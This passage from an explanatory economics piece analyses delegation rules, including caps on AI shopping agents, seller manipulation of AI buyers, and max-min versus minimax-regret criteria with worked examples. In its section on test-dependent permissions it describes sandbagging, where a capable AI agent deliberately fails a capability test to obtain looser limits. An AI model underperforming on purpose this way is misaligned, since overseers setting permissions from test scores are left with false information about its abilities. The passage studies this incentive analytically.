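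The bias towards known brands looks easier to predict. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes an experiment with sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The products differed only in name, so an agent indifferent to brands would have recommended each about 10% of the time. In tests with three models and two languages, no model recommended an invented brand. But this part of the experiment measured what the models do when they have no other reason to choose. A careful human shopper might also pick the name she recognises, and she would lose nothing if the products were the same.

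Sellers can change the bias too. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions to attract AI buyers. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer. The agent's bias is fixed in the delegation model, but here it depends partly on what sellers have learned about the agent, so an estimate from last year may be wrong even if the AI model is the same.

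These experiments are better evidence that biases exist than of how large they are today, because the mock shop had no product detail pages and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, also points out that most earlier studies sent researcher-written queries directly to the models instead of testing the products that consumers use. Real agents remain hard to study at scale because, according to The Indian Express, DoorDash and Uber have reported few orders from them.

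These biases affect which product the agent buys, and their effect changes with the layout, the brands on offer and the speed of the sellers. Because none of them adds the same number of dollars to every purchase, the $500 total limit cannot be relied on to cancel them.

### Permissions that depend on a test

A principal could test an agent and set its permissions based on the result. But a capable agent might fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, if failing gave it more freedom. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) asked when such tests are still useful.

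One extension of the benchmark model limits what the agent can do. An agent with *capability* c can take any action up to c, such as completing an order of at most that size. The principal knows how bias varies with capability but does not know her agent's capability. She gives it a test and sets a cap that depends on the score. An agent can score below its capability but not above it.

Agents will score as high as possible only if a higher score never leads to a lower spending cap. If it did, a capable agent would underperform to get the higher cap.

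A calculation with two equally likely agents shows when this matters. The weak agent can take actions up to 0.8 and the strong one up to 1:

| | Strong agent is less biased | Strong agent is more biased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias of the weak and the strong agent | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.4 |
| Best caps if the principal knows which agent she has | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Expected loss if she knows | 0.042 | 0.042 |
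| Expected loss if she ties those caps to the score | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Expected loss under the best single cap, 0.708 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

When the strong agent is less biased, it gets the higher cap by passing the test. The weak agent would also prefer that cap but cannot pass, so the principal gets the same result as if she knew each agent's capability and bias.

When the strong agent is more biased than the weak one, the person setting the caps would like to give it the lower cap. But the strong agent deliberately fails the test and gets the cap of 0.8 meant for the weak agent, so she would have done better to ignore the score and set one cap for both. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, in general, if bias rises with capability, no set of caps tied to the score improves on the best common cap. If bias falls with capability, testing achieves the same result as full knowledge.

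That common cap is

a = 1 − √E[b² | c > a],

where the average covers only agents capable of exceeding it. The others never reach the cap, so their biases don't affect where it should be.

Bias may also be highest at intermediate levels of capability. In that case, the principal should give agents around those levels the same cap and raise it only for agents that prove themselves much more capable. Bergemann and colleagues consider only rules that cap the agent's actions, but note that other delegation sets can sometimes do slightly better.

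Several AI companies' safety policies, quoted by Bergemann and colleagues, require stricter safeguards for more capable models. This may be sensible, since a more capable model can do more harm, but it gives a model that prefers fewer restrictions an incentive to underperform. A shopping test that unlocks a larger allowance creates no such incentive. However, an agent may be good at shopping and still favour a seller, so the larger allowance is justified only if agents that pass the test are less biased.

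The shopping experiments do not settle whether newer models are more reliable. Newer models usually made fewer mistakes in the mock shop. But when one product had a rating 0.1 higher than the others, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do so about 29% of the time. Even models that followed instructions almost perfectly still favored products in certain positions.

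A principal who deals with an agent repeatedly can judge it by its conduct as well as its test scores. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework of Bergemann and colleagues to permissions that change over time. The principal can make the agent's future permissions depend on its current behaviour, like the regulator that gave a biased firm more freedom after each hire. Tian finds that this can justify giving an agent autonomy in stages, although its freedom need not increase at every stage.

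### Average bias and the spread around it

When every agent has the same capability, a test of capability reveals nothing about bias, and the principal has to rely on her prior. Bergemann and colleagues show that her best rule is then the director's cap on investment,

a = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²),

where b̄ is the mean of the possible biases and σ² their variance. As before, the formula assumes that no possible bias exceeds the cap, and a menu of delegation sets would not improve on it.

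The squared mean and the variance have exactly the same effect on the cap, so Bergemann and colleagues call them *substitutes in control*. But they do not have the same effect on her loss, as these calculations show:

| Mean bias | Cap if the bias equals the mean | Expected loss | Cap if it is 0.1 above or below the mean | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.86 | 0.015 |
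| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.78 | 0.033 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.054 | 0.68 | 0.055 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.59 | 0.073 |

Removing the spread in the agent's bias lowers her loss by 0.007 when the average bias is 0.1, but by only 0.001 when it is 0.3. An agent with a small average bias has a lot of freedom, so it matters a great deal if its actual bias is larger, whereas an agent with a large average bias is already under a tight cap. Lowering the average bias also helps more when there is less spread, so Bergemann and colleagues call the two improvements *complements in value*.

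A cap can change which agent a principal should choose. If she left the agent free, her expected loss would be b̄² + σ², so the squared mean of the agent's bias and its variance would count equally. A cap protects her against the largest biases, so she can accept more variance in exchange for a lower mean. In one of the paper's examples, training methods reduce an AI's average bias but make the remaining bias less predictable. The principal should choose a mean of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11 if she leaves the agent free, but about 0.28 and 0.20 if she can cap it.

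In the last row of the table, a wider spread reduces the principal's loss. The cap stops an agent with a bias of 0.5 from doing much more harm than one with a bias of 0.4, while an agent with a bias of 0.3 makes better use of its freedom. Bergemann and colleagues describe a smaller spread as greater *interpretability*, so their result seems to imply that understanding an AI better can leave the principal worse off.

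But the comparison is between an agent that certainly has the average bias and one whose bias may be higher or lower. Research on a particular AI would instead reveal that AI's bias to the principal. If she learned whether the bias was 0.3 or 0.5 before setting the cap, her expected loss would fall from 0.073 to 0.069. Learning an agent's bias can never harm her in this model, because she could always keep the cap she would have set without the information.

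## How the choice of criterion changes the rule

The cases so far lead to different rules because their principals lack different information and because the economists who studied them used different criteria.

| Model | What the principal does not know | Criterion | Best rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanner's investment decision | The size of the bias | Prior | One cap, if losses are quadratic |
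| Alonso and colleagues' investment decision | How the manager ranks his second choices | Max-min | An interval |
| Frankel's teacher | Her preferences | Max-min | A fixed number of each grade |
| Frankel's hiring manager | Her bias and how much she learns from interviews | Prior | A minimum average test score |
| Armstrong and Vickers's mergers | Which other mergers are possible | Prior | A minimum consumer benefit for each level of profit |
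| Guo and Shmaya's mergers | Which other mergers are possible | Minimax regret | Approval for good mergers and a lottery for the rest |
| He and colleagues' new market | How likely each state is | Minimax regret | A default, a gap and a random interval |
| Jia's new market | How likely each state is, apart from the average | Max-min | A random cap |
| Amador and Bagwell's tariffs | The political pressure | Prior | A ceiling |
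| Amador, Werning and Angeletos's saver | Her future need | Prior | A floor on savings |
| Fudenberg and Liang's hospital | Whether the AI is aligned, and what its inputs reveal | Weighted worst and best cases | A fixed treatment rate and limited inputs |
| Bergemann and colleagues' AI agent | Its bias and its capability | Prior | A cap, tied to a test only if more capable agents are less biased |

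The table does not show the effect of the criterion alone, because the criterion tends to change along with what is unknown. Economists mostly use a prior when the unknown is one or two numbers, and a worst case when it is something larger, such as everything a teacher might want.

The same criterion can also support opposite rules. Frankel's school and the headquarters in *Prior-Free Delegation* both prepare for the worst case across several decisions, but only the school, which knows how performance is distributed, gains from linking the decisions. According to *Prior-Free Delegation*, Alonso and colleagues' result still holds if a principal knows neither the distribution nor how the agent ranks his second choices, and an interval is again a max-min optimal delegation set.

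### One cap under three criteria

To see what the criterion does by itself, suppose the director from the investment case knows that her manager's bias is upward and at most 0.4. The state is uniform, losses are quadratic, and she can set only a single cap c. If the bias is b, the benchmark formula for her expected loss simplifies to

L(c, b) = b²c − 2b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

Under the max-min criterion, she chooses the cap that minimizes her loss under the worst possible bias. The derivative of the loss with respect to the bias b is 2b(c − b), where c is the cap, so the loss rises with the bias as long as the bias is below the cap. The worst bias is therefore the largest possible one, 0.4, and the best cap for a known bias of 0.4 is 0.6.

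Under minimax regret, she compares each cap with the best cap for the true bias, which would have cost her b² − 4b³/3. Let x = 1 − c be the distance of the cap below 1. Subtracting one loss from the other gives a regret of

(x − b)²(x + 2b)/3.

Regret is zero when b = x, because the cap is then exactly right, and it grows as b moves away from x. The largest regret therefore occurs either at b = 0, where it is x³/3, or at b = 0.4, where it is (x³ − 0.48x + 0.128)/3. Lowering the cap increases the regret at b = 0 and reduces the regret at b = 0.4, so the best cap makes them equal. They are equal when 0.48x = 0.128, which gives a cap of about 0.733. In general, the best cap is 1 minus two-thirds of the largest possible bias, if that bias is at most 1/2.

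If she instead has a uniform prior over biases from 0 to 0.4, the mean squared bias is 0.16/3, or about 0.053. The best cap is 1 minus the square root of that mean, about 0.769.

| Criterion | Cap | Loss if the bias is 0 | Loss if the bias is 0.4 | Average loss if every bias is equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-min | 0.600 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| Minimax regret | 0.733 | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.035 |
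| Uniform prior | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.034 |
| Bias known in advance | 1 − b | 0 | 0.075 | 0.032 |

The director's loss under the max-min cap is 0.006 lower than under the regret cap if the manager is as biased as he could be, and 0.015 higher if he is unbiased. The regret cap and the prior's cap are close, and their average losses differ by only 0.0003.

Drawing the cap by lottery would not help her here, although it helps Jia's headquarters. For any given bias, her loss is a convex function of the cap (up to a cap of 1), so her loss under a fixed cap at the lottery's average is no greater than her expected loss under the lottery.

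Each of these caps is also the best cap under some prior. The max-min cap is best if the director is certain that the bias is 0.4. The regret cap is best if she thinks the bias is 0.4 with probability 4/9 and zero otherwise. Using the hospital's Hurwicz criterion would amount to replacing 4/9 with the weight on the worst case. A director who cannot decide between the criteria could ask which of these beliefs is closest to her own.

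### What a prior adds

A director usually knows more about her managers' biases than the range they fall in. Suppose nine in ten of her past managers were unbiased and the tenth had a bias of 0.4. If she uses that record as her prior, the best cap is about 0.87 and her expected loss is 0.010. Her expected loss would be 0.014 with the regret cap and 0.027 with the max-min cap. The max-min cap does so much worse because it is designed for a manager she has little reason to expect.

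But the record may not apply to the new manager. If his bias is 0.4, a cap of 0.87 gives her an expected loss of 0.098, compared with 0.083 if she fixes the investment at 1/2 herself. At that bias, even the uniform prior's cap is slightly worse than fixing the investment. For every bias she considers possible, the max-min cap and the regret cap are both better than fixing the investment.

### When nobody can write down a prior

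The director needs only one number from her prior, the mean squared bias. To form a prior over teachers, a school would have to assign probabilities to every way a teacher's satisfaction might depend on each student's work and grade. Even a school with long experience of teachers could hardly do this credibly.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2019), a survey of incentive design under limited knowledge, presents worst-case models as a complement to models with priors. Worst-case models are useful partly because some priors are hard even to formulate. Carroll gives the examples of what bidders in an auction believe about each other's beliefs, and how they might resell the goods afterwards.

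A guarantee avoids this difficulty because it holds whatever the agent wants, within the limits the principal has assumed. It may also be easier to agree on. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that conclusions based on weak assumptions can win wide consensus, while strong assumptions invite sharp disagreement. This matters when the principal is a group. For example, the members of a trade agreement might agree on the range of political pressure but disagree about how often it is high.

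### Counting the cost of too little discretion

The director's regret includes what she loses by restricting an unbiased manager, a loss that the max-min criterion ignores. The regret cap makes her largest loss from giving too little discretion equal to her largest loss from giving too much.

Manski defends minimax regret on similar grounds, as a way to balance two kinds of error. His formulas apply to a choice between two medical treatments. Suppose the standard treatment is known to cure 50% of patients, and a new one cures somewhere between 45% and 90%. The max-min criterion selects the standard treatment because its worst-case cure rate is higher. But choosing the standard treatment could lower the cure rate by as much as 40 percentage points compared with the new one, while choosing the new treatment could lower it by at most 5. Minimax regret therefore selects the new treatment.

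If the planner can divide the patients between the treatments, then under minimax regret they give the new treatment to 89% of the patients, which lowers the largest regret from 5 points to about 4.4. The regret cap is a similar compromise. It will almost certainly be too high or too low, but never by as much as a cap chosen for one extreme could be.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics of max-min rules usually object that real decision-makers rarely plan for the most extreme case. Carroll replies that they rarely have a complete prior either, so max-min models and models with a prior both simplify how people decide. He adds that an economist can use the max-min criterion to identify what is special about a rule without claiming that anyone maximizes a worst case. He and his colleagues likewise say that their principal need not expect the worst case.

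These replies justify studying max-min rules, but a principal choosing a rule still needs to ask whether its worst case is credible. It is easy to imagine a manager with a bias of 0.4, but hard to imagine one who invests less after good news, as in the worst case for a gap in Alonso and colleagues' model.

Pessimism does not always lead to tighter limits. In the same authors' example with two product lines, the director gave the manager complete freedom because a limit on the total change might have distorted the mix.

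A max-min optimal rule can also be needlessly bad. In the unfamiliar market with a bias of 0.2, no fixed set has a better guarantee than complete freedom, but a cap of 0.8 guarantees just as much, is never worse, and is better in every state between 0.6 and 1. Carroll reports that Börgers (2017) proposed refining the max-min criterion to deal with such cases. Carroll thinks economists can often still learn from the simpler rule, but headquarters has no reason to prefer complete freedom to the cap.

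### Who decides what is possible?

Suppose the director now decides that the bias could be as large as 0.5. Her max-min cap falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and her regret cap falls from 0.733 to 0.667. If she has a prior, she can weight the new possibility by how likely she thinks it is. Adding a 1% chance of a 0.5 bias to the uniform prior lowers the cap only from 0.769 to 0.765. If she cannot put any upper bound on the bias, the max-min cap stays at 0.5 and the regret cap falls to about 0.63.

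The rule also depends on the assumed range of states. He and colleagues designed their rule for states between 0 and 1. *Prior-Free Delegation* cites a model by Carrasco and Moreira (2013) with unbounded states, where the principal is also unsure of the distribution and should leave the agent completely free.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) show in *Robust Robustness* that any rule that is best under some prior is also max-min optimal for a suitably chosen ambiguity set. For example, the cap of 0.769 is max-min optimal for a director who considers only those distributions of the bias under which her expected loss from that cap is no greater than under the uniform distribution. A principal who justifies a rule as max-min optimal therefore also has to be able to defend the ambiguity set.

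A prior needs defending too, and it requires more judgements because the director has to choose probabilities as well as a range. Manski advises basing the list of possibilities on plausible theory and available data. A director with records of past managers could take the range from those records even if she did not trust the frequencies.

### Regret compared with what?

The regret cap of 0.733 depends on comparing the director with one who knows the bias. If she were instead compared with a principal who also sees the state, as in He and colleagues' benchmark, her regret would equal her loss and the regret cap would be 0.6, the same as the max-min cap.

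Carroll accepts this flexibility and says that the right criterion is whichever one expresses useful insights. A principal who has to act needs a more definite answer. She could compare her result with the one she would have gotten if she had known everything she could realistically have learned. The director might learn the manager's bias from references or past decisions, but she will never see the state before he does. If his bias is 0.4, she loses 0.075 even with the best cap, and it makes little sense for her to regret that part of the loss.

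A related objection is that an option she would never choose can change which rule has the smallest regret. Suppose company policy allows only a cap of 0.7 or one of 0.75, and she compares each with the better of the two for the true bias. Then the company also allows her to set no cap:

| Rule | Largest regret with two options | Largest regret with three options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of 0.7 | 0.0038 | 0.0090 |
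| Cap of 0.75 | 0.0042 | 0.0052 |
| No cap | Not allowed | 0.0817 |

She chooses the 0.7 cap when there are two options, but the 0.75 cap when "no cap" is added as a third. Having no cap would be by far the worst choice by this criterion. But it would be perfect for an unbiased manager, so allowing it raises the standard for comparison at zero bias, and the tighter cap falls further short. A manager who wanted more freedom could therefore gain by getting "no cap" onto the list, even knowing she would reject it. This cannot happen under the max-min criterion or with a prior, because she then scores each rule without reference to the others.

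Economists call the violated principle the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces the objection to Savage's 1951 paper and finds that such violations are very common under minimax regret. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Chernoff concluded in 1954 that a reasonable criterion should always satisfy the principle, but did not explain why. Binmore later agreed with his conclusion. Amartya Sen replied that breaking such an axiom does not by itself discredit a criterion, because the context of the decision matters. *Econometrics For Decision Making* adds that when only one choice minimizes the largest regret, no other choice is at least as good in every state and better in some.

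Minimax regret also satisfies a weaker version of the principle. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains, adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state cannot change the choice. For example, the director's choice would stay the same if she added a cap of 0.5 to her original two, since 0.7 is better at every bias up to 0.4. If she can already set any cap, allowing gaps or lotteries would not change her benchmark, because no other rule beats the best cap when the bias is known. The objection is therefore most serious when someone else controls which options she may consider.

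Carroll notes that when decisions come in stages, a principal who uses a worst-case criterion may, except in special cases, later want to abandon the plan that looked best at the start. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives conditions that characterize a version of minimax regret without this problem.

### Does a guarantee survive small mistakes?

A principal who is unsure of her prior may be just as unsure of which distributions belong in her ambiguity set. Ball and Kattwinkel therefore ask whether a guarantee still approximately holds for distributions just outside the set.

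The paper's opening example is a seller who knows only the median of what buyers would pay. If the median is $100, charging $100 sells at least half the time and so guarantees her an average of $50. But if the true median is $99.99, she might sell nothing at that price.

Guo and Shmaya's rule for single merger proposals has the same weakness. If the authority assumes that every merger is worth at least 0.5 to the firm, its rule guarantees a regret of at most 1/3 under that assumption. But suppose one merger is worth only 0.49 to the firm and 1 to the authority, and another is worth 1 to the firm and nothing to the authority. The authority would approve the first for certain and the second half the time. The firm expects 0.5 from proposing the second, so it hides the first, and the authority's regret is 1. If the first merger had been worth 0.5 to the firm, it would have been willing to propose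 it, and the regret would have been zero.

The director's cap does not have this problem. If she sets it at 0.6 and the bias is 0.41 instead of 0.4, her expected loss rises only from 0.075 to 0.076. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that a guarantee is robust to small errors whenever the principal's payoff under the rule changes continuously with whatever she is unsure of. In the merger case, the principal's payoff jumps because a tiny change in the firm's payoff changes which merger the firm proposes.

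The authority could allow for a small mistake by assuming a minimum of 0.45 instead of 0.5, which would raise the guaranteed regret only from 0.333 to 0.355. But the guarantee would then fail in the same way just below 0.45. Ball and Kattwinkel propose expanding the ambiguity set to include every distribution within a chosen distance of it, then finding the best rule for the larger set. With a suitable measure of distance, any guarantee over the larger set passes their test.

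One worked example is a seller who minimizes regret and assumes a lowest amount that a buyer might pay. When that amount is high enough, the original rule often charges exactly that price, so a buyer who values the good slightly less is never offered a price he would accept. In some of those cases, the revised rule instead charges prices spread over a range just below the assumed minimum. This raises the seller's regret for buyers within the range she originally considered, but lowers it for those just below it.
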